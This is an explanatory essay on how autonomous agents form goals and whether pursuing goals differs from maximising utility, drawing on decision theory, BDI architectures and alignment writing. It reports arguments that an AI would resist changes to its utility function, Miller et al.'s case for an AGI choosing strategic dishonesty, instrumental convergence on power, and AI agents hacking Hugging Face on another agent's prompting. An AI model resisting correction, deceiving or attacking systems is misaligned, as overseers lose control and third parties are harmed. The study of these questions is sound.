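# How autonomous agents generate their own goals, and whether pursuing goals differs from maximising utility

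## What goals and utility functions are

An autonomous agent is a person, animal or machine that perceives its surroundings and chooses its actions without anyone dictating each step. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists mostly explain its behaviour by what it is trying to bring about, which they describe in terms of either goals or utility. An agent with a goal adopts it, works towards it and eventually drops it. A utility function gives every possible outcome a value on a single scale, and an agent that maximises utility chooses the action with the highest expected value. The two descriptions are fairly easy to reconcile while an agent's aims stay fixed, but autonomous agents keep acquiring aims that nobody gave them.

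Suppose a delivery robot takes a parcel to a third-floor office and finds the door locked. Its map shows a front desk where staff keep spare keys, so it goes back down to fetch one. Nobody told it to get a key. It formed that goal when it found the door locked, and it will drop the goal once the door is open.

### Goals, and what makes something a goal

A goal is a condition that an agent tries to bring about or maintain. The robot's memory also holds conditions that are not goals, such as the corridor being empty or the battery being at 60 per cent. Having the key is a goal because the robot adopts it on finding the door locked and plans a route to the desk to achieve it. The robot drops the goal once it has the key, or sooner if someone opens the door from inside. A goal is therefore a fact about the agent more than about its surroundings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this point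 in *The Structure of Agents*, part of their textbook on artificial intelligence, with an automated taxi that could be in the same place at the same time but heading for a different destination.

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) defines ends (the usual philosophical word for goals) as the things people pursue, whether or not they should, so a foolish or wicked goal is still a goal. He also separates pursuing a thing from valuing it, which means an agent's goals can change while the things it cares about stay the same. His car is always valuable to him, but he pursues it only when he has left it on a hill and the parking brake fails, and only until he has secured it.

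In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own and that the goal belongs to whoever runs them, but he thinks this description fits AI agents less and less well. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and pursues some of them for decades. He admits that nobody has yet defined exactly what increases along this scale. The lack of a definition matters little for the robot, since an engineer can find where its program adopts goals, plans for them and drops them.

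### Final, instrumental and constitutive goals

Schmidtz sorts goals by imagining that he wakes up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run for its own sake, the run is a final goal. If he runs to be healthy, it is an instrumental goal, a means to another goal. If he wants aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive goal, because running is a form of exercise rather than a means to it. "Get some exercise" is too general to act on until he chooses a form of it, and he may choose between the run and a stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on his knees or whether the noise will bother the neighbours. A goal can be of more than one kind, as when he runs both for pleasure and for his health.

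Having the key is instrumental for the robot because it helps with the delivery but completes no part of it. Placing the parcel on the desk inside the office is constitutive of the delivery, which is complete once the parcel is there.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, usually call final goals "terminal". *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, illustrates instrumental goals with the example of opening a car door, which people do to drive somewhere rather than because they enjoy opening doors. Computer scientists often call instrumental goals subgoals.

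Means can serve ends in more ways than the car door example shows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes examples of several. A means can cause its end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or be part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. It can also fulfil a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or prevent an obstacle, as vaccination prevents an illness that might stop a pupil from finishing the school year. The robot's key, like the conference registration, fulfils a precondition.

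An instrumental goal also depends on the goal above it. Schmidtz observes that someone who pursues one thing purely for the sake of another loses the reason to pursue it when the further end is gone. If the sender cancels the delivery, the robot has no reason left to fetch the key. The higher goal, however, seldom determines the means. Philosophers call a person incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only by intending a certain means, and still refuses to intend that means. If she believes that either of two means would work, she can decline either one without being incoherent. If the office has a back door, the robot can use it and leave the key where it is, so even this small case of forming a new goal involves a choice.

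### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Bentham and Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it for preference of any kind, including a preference for giving one's money to charity.

Actions seldom have certain results, so an agent that goes by utility needs a way to score an action whose outcome it cannot foresee. The standard score is expected utility, an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

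EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that action, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella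 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Decisions under uncertainty therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes.

The gaps in utility between outcomes can be measured from an agent's choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she no longer minds which she gets. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary, as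 they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That procedure takes for granted that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for this to hold. They considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

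- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then it likes the first at least as much as the third. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, then some gamble between the better and the worse of those two is exactly as good, for the agent, as the one in the middle.
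- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. U is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

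Each condition has critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ greatly in kind. A reasonable person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one on every question. Continuity fails for anyone who regards some outcome as infinitely good or bad. A common defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be exploited.

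The theorem concerns how preferences can be represented, not the mechanism that produces them, so an agent that fits it need not contain any utilities or compute any averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility credits several philosophers with the point that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. They add that the same agent also fits a rival description, in which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility. Decision theorists disagree about what the numbers stand for. According to the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others take it to be merely a convenient way of writing preferences down.

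An agent can behave as if it maximises a utility function without having one in its program. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with a program of three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; if the left square is clean, move right; if the right square is clean, move left. They count this agent as rational in that world, although its program contains no utility function. They also hold that any rational agent must behave as if it were trying to maximise the expected value of a utility function, but this claim is only about behaviour.

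The word "preference" is similarly ambiguous. If an agent's preferences are its choices, as many economists assume, they are automatically complete, because the agent always does something. If they are judgements about what is better, they may be incomplete, because an agent may have to choose between two options while having no view about how they compare. Anyone who applies the theorem to a machine has to decide which kind of preference they mean.

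### Goal-based and utility-based agents

When programmers build agents, on the other hand, the mechanism matters most. Russell and Norvig use the example of a taxi to distinguish goal-based designs from utility-based ones. At a junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and its current position isn't enough to determine which is correct. A goal-based taxi stores a description of a desirable situation, such as being at the passenger's destination, and a model of how the world works and what its own actions do. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads there. This design is flexible because the passenger only has to change the destination to send the taxi elsewhere, whereas a taxi that ran on fixed rules for each junction would need new rules throughout. When it starts to rain, the taxi can also revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the behaviour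 that depends on the brakes adjusts.

Many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. Goals alone draw only what Russell and Norvig call "a crude binary distinction" between satisfactory and unsatisfactory states. A utility-based taxi instead has a number for each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They give two kinds of case in which goals are inadequate but utilities still allow a rational decision. First, goals may conflict, as speed and safety do, and the utility function then specifies how much of one to give up for the other. Second, there may be several goals, none of them certain to be achieved, so the agent has to weigh each goal's importance against its likelihood of success. For example, a taxi might have to choose between trying for a fare worth 10 with a 30 per cent chance of getting it and one worth 4 with a 90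 per cent chance. The expected utilities are 3 and 3.6, so it should try for the smaller fare.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth similarly distinguish simple goals from more complex preferences in *Agent Design Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. They define a simple goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true in a final state, such as "Sam has coffee". Their example of more complex preferences is a doctor who must consider suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost.

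An agent can "have" a utility function in the sense that it acts as if it were maximising one, or in the sense that it stores one, and neither guarantees the other. The vacuum cleaner acts as if it had a utility function but does not store one. A machine may also store a utility function but fail to maximise it because the calculation is too large. Russell and Norvig concede that computational complexity usually makes perfect rationality unattainable, and Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. Arguments about whether an agent "really" maximises utility often go wrong by switching between the two senses.

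### Coming to have a goal

In both textbook designs, the objective is set before the agent acts. A passenger names the taxi's destination, or a designer writes a utility function to match the standard she will use to judge the taxi's performance. Russell and Norvig then describe goal execution, which is planning and acting to achieve a goal already adopted. Goal generation is the process by which an agent acquires a new goal. For the delivery robot, generation is the step from "the door is locked" to "get the key", and execution is the trip to the front desk. Even in this example, generation depended on execution, because the robot discovered that it needed a key only by trying to deliver the parcel.

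Schmidtz distinguishes choosing an end from pursuing it because a person's reasons for choosing it can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. A student who feels lukewarm about every subject may choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself, and may later study it for its own sake. Looking only at how she pursues the goal would not reveal how she came to have it.

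Agents can also get new goals from outside. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of them had adopted the goal of hacking the site, and Levine says they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse. One is where new goals come from. In the locked door example, the new goal is a means to a goal the agent already had. The philosophy student is harder to explain this way, and so is a child who takes up a game for no further purpose.

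The other question is whether one fixed utility function can describe an agent that keeps forming goals. It seems to for the robot as described, because outcomes in which the parcel arrives get high numbers and the key matters only as a way of reaching them. But if the robot, after a month of fetching keys, keeps collecting them when it has nothing to deliver, one could say either that its utility function has changed or that a single function, defined over the robot's whole history and not just over where the parcels end up, ranked key-collecting highly from the start. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not decide between these descriptions, because it applies to one set of preferences at a time and leaves open what counts as an outcome and whether the agent will have the same preferences tomorrow.

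## The view that every new goal is a means to a fixed utility function

The simplest explanation of why the delivery robot came to want the key is that the key served an underlying aim that never changed. On this view, an agent has a fixed utility function and changing beliefs, which together determine the best plan. A "new goal" is just a state that the best plan passes through. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this view in the 2000s and 2010s, mainly to predict how very capable machines would behave.

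### Deriving a goal from utility and beliefs

Suppose that a completed delivery is worth 10 to the robot and a failed one 0. At the locked door, it estimates that it will complete the delivery with probability 0.9 if it has the key and 0.2 if it does not, since somebody might happen to come out. Fetching the key costs 1 in time and battery. The two options score:

- Fetch the key: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
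- Wait at the door: 0.2 × 10 = 2

The robot therefore sets off for the front desk. Having the key raises the value of its position from 2 to 9, and because that gain of 7 exceeds the 1 unit of utility lost on the errand, "get the key" becomes a goal, even though the utility function has no term for keys. With these utilities, any errand that uses up 1 unit is worth running if it raises the chance of delivery by more than a tenth.

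If the robot then tries the handle and finds the door open, the chance of success becomes 0.95 with or without the key. Fetching the key now scores 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and going straight in scores 9.5. The robot no longer has the goal of fetching the key, and it did not need to make a separate decision to drop it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, makes the same kind of calculation for a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so he wants to give it to her. Penicillin has no utility of its own. If he came to believe that it caused pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but his utility function would not change.

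The formula for expected utility maps each action directly to its outcomes and contains no subgoals. A planner can use subgoals once it represents the events in between. If some state B reliably leads to C, however B comes about, the planner can look for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B, which is much quicker than searching through every sequence of actions. Yudkowsky therefore calls subgoals "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and a planner should discard them wherever B does not lead to C. For example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the shop will not tear off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would get him in.

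An agent therefore does not need a final goal for everything it must do. Yudkowsky responds to the worry that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. He replies that it would eat as a means to spreading its genes, just as people open car doors as a means to other ends. It also follows that the value of a means should not be added to the value of its end, since according to Arbital this counts the same good more than once. If the robot's key is worth 7 and the delivery 10, a robot that gets the key and completes the delivery has gained 10, not 17.

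### Longer plans and learned values

Most plans have several steps, and the standard way to score them is backward induction, which calculates expected utilities from the last step to the first. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At each choice, the agent works out the expected utility of taking each branch and then choosing as well as possible afterwards, and it takes the branch with the highest value.

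Suppose that the front desk has the right key with probability 0.8, and that the robot has time for only one trip. Standing at the door is worth 9 with the key and 2 without it. Reaching the desk is therefore worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Subtracting 1 for the trip leaves 6.6, which is still well above the 2 for standing at the door without the key, so "reach the desk" becomes a goal as well. If the robot needed a pass for the lift, it could work out the value of the pass from the 7.6, and repeat the process for as many steps as the plan requires.

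Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, uses the same idea. The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function V gives each state the total the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ equal to 1, a reward of 10 for a delivery and −1 for the trip, the formula gives the same numbers for the robot as before. The value of every state comes from the rewards that follow it.

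A learning agent can also estimate V from experience, without a map of doors and desks. After enough deliveries, it assigns a high value to holding a key at a locked door, and it heads for that state without working out again why keys are useful. Such an agent can be slow to give up a subgoal. If the building replaces its locks with card readers, the robot may keep fetching keys until it has revised its estimates, whereas an ideal planner would stop as soon as it learned of the change.

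The view is attractive mainly because an agent can use one calculation to form goals, choose between means, weigh the key against a flat battery and drop whatever no longer helps. Ranking outcomes on a single scale may also protect the agent from exploitation, because an agent with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. The calculation also works for any utility function. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips.

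The view also yields predictions about machines whose final goals nobody knows. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the final goals of a superintelligent AI would be hard to predict but that some of its instrumental goals would not be. Omohundro and Bostrom made the same argument earlier, and expected capable agents to pursue survival and resources because both help with almost any final goal. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

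### Why such an agent would protect its utility function

The robot's utility function is stored in its memory, where a technician could overwrite it. Suppose she offers to replace it with one that rewards clean windows. The robot has to compare a future in which it delivers parcels with one in which it cleans windows, and it can only do so using its current function, which rewards deliveries. The window-cleaning future scores 0 however clean the windows are, so the robot will refuse the replacement if it can.

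*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip-making machine that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because its current goal is still to make paperclips, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the paperclip goal will usually win. Alignment writers often use Gandhi as a human example. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die.

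This argument assumes that the agent can foresee how a different utility function would change its later actions, which a robot with no model of its own program cannot do. It also assumes that the agent judges the future by its current function. An agent that judged each future by the function it would have by then would accept a function that gave every outcome a high score.

Something like this happens in "wireheading", where an agent tampers with its internal record of success instead of succeeding. Miller and colleagues do not count this as an exception, because they think such an agent was trying to maximise the recorded number all along and its designers were mistaken about its final goal. They may be right, but then an observer who knows that an agent will protect its final goal may still not know what that goal is.

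J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random. This bias is weaker than a rule that every rational agent must follow, and it fails in some cases.

### Strategic reasons to change it

Miller and colleagues report that Omohundro himself named three exceptions to the rule that an agent will keep its utility function unchanged. The agent may have preferences about the form of the function, or the function may take a lot of resources to store. The agent may also do better against other agents if they can see that its function has changed. For example, it may deter an attack by coming to want revenge even when taking revenge would leave it worse off.

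Miller and colleagues develop the last of these for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. They argue that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better, by the standard of its current function, as a result. This can happen when the benefit comes from the change itself, and not just from the behaviour that follows, which the AGI could apparently adopt without changing its function. In their example, a villain threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different utility function, and he has a brain scanner, so a change in behaviour alone would not satisfy him.

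Less exotic cases involve promises. Suppose an AGI would gain if Alice treated it well, and it offers her a reward for doing so. Alice expects it to break its promise, because it would gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. If the AGI could visibly give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, she would trust it and both would gain. This works only if Alice can see at least part of the change and the AGI cares how she acts, so a machine much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to do it.

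Honesty can also leave an agent worse off. In another of their examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it cannot tell which it faces. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AGI. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI will get 5 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements, and the AGI always gets 8. An AGI in that position should not make itself honest, even though honesty would have helped it with Alice.

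A series of such changes can leave an agent opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a utility function that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a third machine that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because peace would bring so many extra thumbtacks that their shared function favours it even if no paperclips are made. The former paperclip maximiser now opposes paperclips, although it judged every change by the function it had at the time. Miller and colleagues argue that it should have accepted the first change only if it also made itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original function.

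These cases are thought experiments, and they leave most of the view intact because the agent still derives each change from the utility function it already has. But they show that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function may later adopt a different one.

### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers her some. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines cake that a friend offers her. On Monday she had the goal but no cake to eat, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

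The argument depends on distinguishing means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Ronya may have had a poor reason for giving up cake, but that would be a failure of ends-rationality, and the instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means. Southan and colleagues claim only that an AI system that discarded its goals would not be making a mistake about means. They do not predict that AI systems will discard their goals.

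An obvious reply is that Ronya will miss no cakes if she keeps her goal and one if she abandons it, so by Monday's standard she should keep it. Southan and colleagues answer that the missed cake is not a failure of *her* goal, because by then she no longer has it. A reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong called this a dispute over words. He used "terminal goal" to mean whatever an agent cares about in the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, and Gandhi would plainly not be content to become a murderer who felt no regret.

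Each side is right about a different kind of agent. A utility function of the sort Yudkowsky describes ranks whole futures, so Monday's function can rank a future with Tuesday's cake above one without it, whatever Ronya will want on Tuesday. An expected utility maximiser with that function cannot knowingly abandon its goal for nothing, because it would be choosing the option it scores lower. But someone who wants to see a film tonight does not usually take precautions against losing interest by the afternoon, and many goals are like this. If an AI's goals are too, its skill at finding means gives no reason to expect it to defend them. Predicting that it will defend them requires the further premise that it ranks futures by a standard that does not depend on what it will want later.

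### Why suppose that the goal is fixed?

Even if an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, a capable machine might never have had one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised this doubt in June 2022, in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* He observed that writers on alignment usually assumed that an AGI has a single final goal, that an outermost process decides which of its abilities to use to pursue that goal, and that nothing the machine learns or thinks can change the goal. He compared the outermost process to a wrapper around everything else.

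nostalgebraist pointed out that the wrapper does not explain why the machine is good at anything. A paperclip maximiser that plays chess well does so because it has a routine for winning at chess, and the goal of maximising paperclips does not help it find a move. The same is true of more general abilities, such as planning or working out what other people are thinking. Humans are highly capable in these ways and can use their abilities for almost any purpose, yet their goals change over time, often with their approval. nostalgebraist accepted that a machine with a wrapper would resist changes to its goal, but this did not explain how it would come to have a wrapper. Showing that a rational agent's preferences must be consistent did not help either, since preferences can be consistent at every moment and still change.

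A week later, nostalgebraist (2022) explained in a second post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, why he thought the question mattered. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, as she learns more about the world. A fixed-goal agent in her place would always use its adult abilities to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might realise that the idea was confused, but it could not act on the discovery. Nobody could argue it out of its goal, and because it would push the world to an extreme, even a small difference between its goal and other people's could be disastrous for them. He thought researchers should concentrate on not building such a mind.

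Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to the first post that Yudkowsky thinks goals start out unstable, not fixed. On this view, training or self-modification makes them more stable, because a system that keeps steering in one direction has more effect than one that keeps changing course. Even an agent whose goals vary from day to day can favour this development, since every day it would prefer a stable goal, though a different one each time.

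Another example from that discussion is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at each full moon and then wants quite different things. Human Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. If she can do neither, the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise between their goals, which would serve both better than endlessly undoing each other's work. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares (2023) likewise denies that practical AI systems must be neatly organised around one objective, and expects the first artificial minds to be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no separate component that holds the goal.

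The alignment researcher Quintin Pope agreed with nostalgebraist and went further. In his view, a learning system has something more like a spread of values than one goal or a short list. Different values become active in different situations, and the spread shifts as the system meets new situations. The system may even adopt a new value to settle questions its existing values leave open. For example, a person whose values amount to "don't steal" and "be kind" has little to guide her in choosing a charity. She might take up utilitarianism to decide, find that it sometimes recommends stealing, and then restrict or revise it until it fits with her other values. Pope thought that most learning systems capable of having values would go through something like this.

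He also granted that a mind's competing values, if sophisticated enough, ought to settle on a joint policy under which none could be better satisfied without another being less satisfied. The mind would then act as though it had a utility function, much like Alice after her compromise. The remaining dispute is over whether that policy would last. A utility function that already ranks every possible outcome covers every situation, but values learned from experience do not, and on Pope's account the mind has to add to them or revise them when it meets a situation they don't cover.

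Other replies questioned how much the wrapper matters. One commenter pointed out that a mind with changing aims would still want resources and survival most of the time, so some of the reasons for worry apply to it too. Vladimir Nesov argued in response to the second post that an AGI without a fixed goal might decide to build a fixed-goal agent, as the most efficient way to get things done on a large scale. A later review of the first post, however, judged the pull towards a fixed goal to be close to nothing. The reviewer distrusted any argument about what AI systems will do that ignores their training data, because the data have mattered enormously for every system so far.

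The human example shows that a mind can be highly capable without a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about machines that can rewrite themselves, since people can barely do this and Bensinger's argument is mostly about what happens once an agent can. But besides stability being useful, his argument requires that the conflict between an agent's present and future goals harm the agent enough to be worth ending, and that the agent have a way to end it. Alice's two selves compete for the same body every month, whereas a person who gives up chess for gardening usually has no such conflict and seldom wishes she had bound herself to keep playing chess.

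### Subgoals that leave room for other subgoals

The participants in that exchange mostly treated a subgoal as the same kind of thing as a final goal, only lower in the hierarchy. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, argue that this is a mistake. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he does not mind if the oven melts or the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But if he sets out to get cocoa powder before baking, a melted oven or broken eggs would matter a great deal, because he still needs the oven and the eggs for the cake. His subgoal of getting cocoa powder therefore includes an unstated condition that he should not make his other subgoals much harder.

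The robot's calculation includes such conditions as long as it scores whole plans. Suppose the robot could reach the desk faster by leaving the parcel in the corridor, where the parcel has a 30 per cent chance of being stolen. This plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it scores at most 6.3, even if nothing is deducted for the trip. Carrying the parcel still scores 8. But if an engineer gave "get the key" to a separate program as its entire objective, that program would treat the key as the baker treats his cake, and nothing in its objective would lead it to protect the parcel.

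Wentworth and Lorell's next example is a chef who wants only the long-term success of his restaurant. He doesn't know what the next customers will order, so while he bakes a cake he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that likely orders would need. He also shares the kitchen with other chefs, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Because the cake is a subgoal, he leaves clean plates and counter space, which are useful for nearly everything, free for his colleagues, and even cleans a counter when he has a moment. He might seize all the plates and space if the cake were his final goal.

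This resembles what alignment researchers call corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it and not to get in their way. But the chef is considerate only towards people who share his final goal, and he might not care what happens to a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell suggest extending this consideration to everyone by protecting access to resources that are useful for almost any purpose. An agent that avoided interfering with anyone's access to them would mostly stay out of everyone's way. They then ask whether an agent needs a final goal at all, and propose trying to build an agent whose highest goals are instrumental, like the chef's goal of making a cake. They offer this as a direction for research, starting with a precise definition of an instrumental goal that includes all its unstated conditions.

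It is hard to say where such goals would get their value. In the robot's calculation, the key is worth 7 only because the delivery is worth 10. An agent with no final goal needs another source of value, and one candidate is usefulness across a wide range of possible final goals. Tarsney makes this idea precise by asking what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would probably pursue. He finds that power over future outcomes is useful in this sense, but that neither power nor any other goal useful to most agents is enough to rank every pair of options. An agent guided only by such goals would often have no basis for choosing between its options.

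## The view that goals are commitments which an agent adopts, keeps and drops

An ideal expected utility maximiser has no reason to hold on to a subgoal, because it can work out the best plan again whenever it learns something new. Real agents cannot do this, because planning takes time and the world may change before they finish. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people cope with this limit by settling on goals and then mostly leaving them settled. If he is right, the goal of getting the key, once adopted, shapes what the delivery robot thinks about next, and the robot needs a reason to drop it.

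### Why an intention is not just a desire

Decision theorists usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires. Bratman adds intentions, which are commitments to act in a certain way or bring about a certain result. Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical. One of her favourite artists then announces a show near Washington. If the two are on the same night, she can want to go to both without being confused, but she cannot rationally intend to. Her intention to see the musical also settles whether she will go to New York, which her desire left open, so she can move on to working out how to get from the station to the theatre.

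In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. They describe an agent who plans to attend a meeting. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and takes her attendance for granted when planning the rest of her day. Her plan therefore gives her a problem to solve and leaves her fewer options to think about.

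To be useful, plans have to be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. They also have to be fairly stable, since an agent that keeps reopening its plans saves no effort by having them. But plans can be incomplete. An agent may decide to buy a book and leave open how she will pay for it. She can then also plan to spend all her cash at lunch, which would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash. Leaving details open lets her fit them to what she learns later, as long as she settles them in time to carry out the plan.

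Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, argue that a combination of beliefs and desires could do all this. For example, the theatregoer might want to see the musical, want to avoid reopening the question, and believe that she will go. Cariani thinks that an engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a state that plays a special role in the design deserves its own component whatever it is made of. This is reasonable for the robot, whose intentions might be entries in a list that its planner reads, and whose desires might be numbers in a table. Intentions deserve their own component here because adding "get the key" to the list changes how the robot reasons, while raising a number in the table does not.

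### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists call designs of this kind belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the agent's information, desires as its motivation and intentions as the outcome of its deliberation. At the locked door, the robot's loop runs as follows:

1. Perceive. The robot tries the handle and comes to believe that the door is locked.
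2. Generate options. The robot already intends to deliver the parcel, so it now has to find a way in. A component called the means-end reasoner searches a library of known plans and proposes fetching the key or waiting for the occupant. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options that serve no existing plan, such as using a free charging point nearby.
3. Filter. The robot discards options that conflict with its other plans. If it intends to deliver a second parcel in ten minutes, it cannot wait an hour for the occupant.
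4. Commit. The robot weighs the options that are left and adopts one of them. "Get the key" is now an intention.
5. Plan. The robot chooses a route to the front desk, in as much detail as it needs to set off.
6. Execute. The robot goes to the lift.
7. Reconsider. The robot keeps its intention unless something gives it reason to reopen the question.

For the goal of getting the key, generation ends at step 4 and execution begins at step 5. However, planning the route may reveal that the robot needs a pass for the lift, which sends it back to step 2 with a new problem. The line between generation and execution therefore falls at the commitment to each particular goal, and an agent may cross it many times during one delivery. (Whether present AI agents have such a line is a separate question.)

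Such an agent can still use expected utility. Bratman and colleagues leave open how it weighs options at step 4, and Cariani assumes it compares their expected values. The robot could use the same figures as before, 8 for fetching the key and 2 for waiting. Unlike the ideal maximiser, it scores only the few options that pass the filter, and it doesn't score them again at every step.

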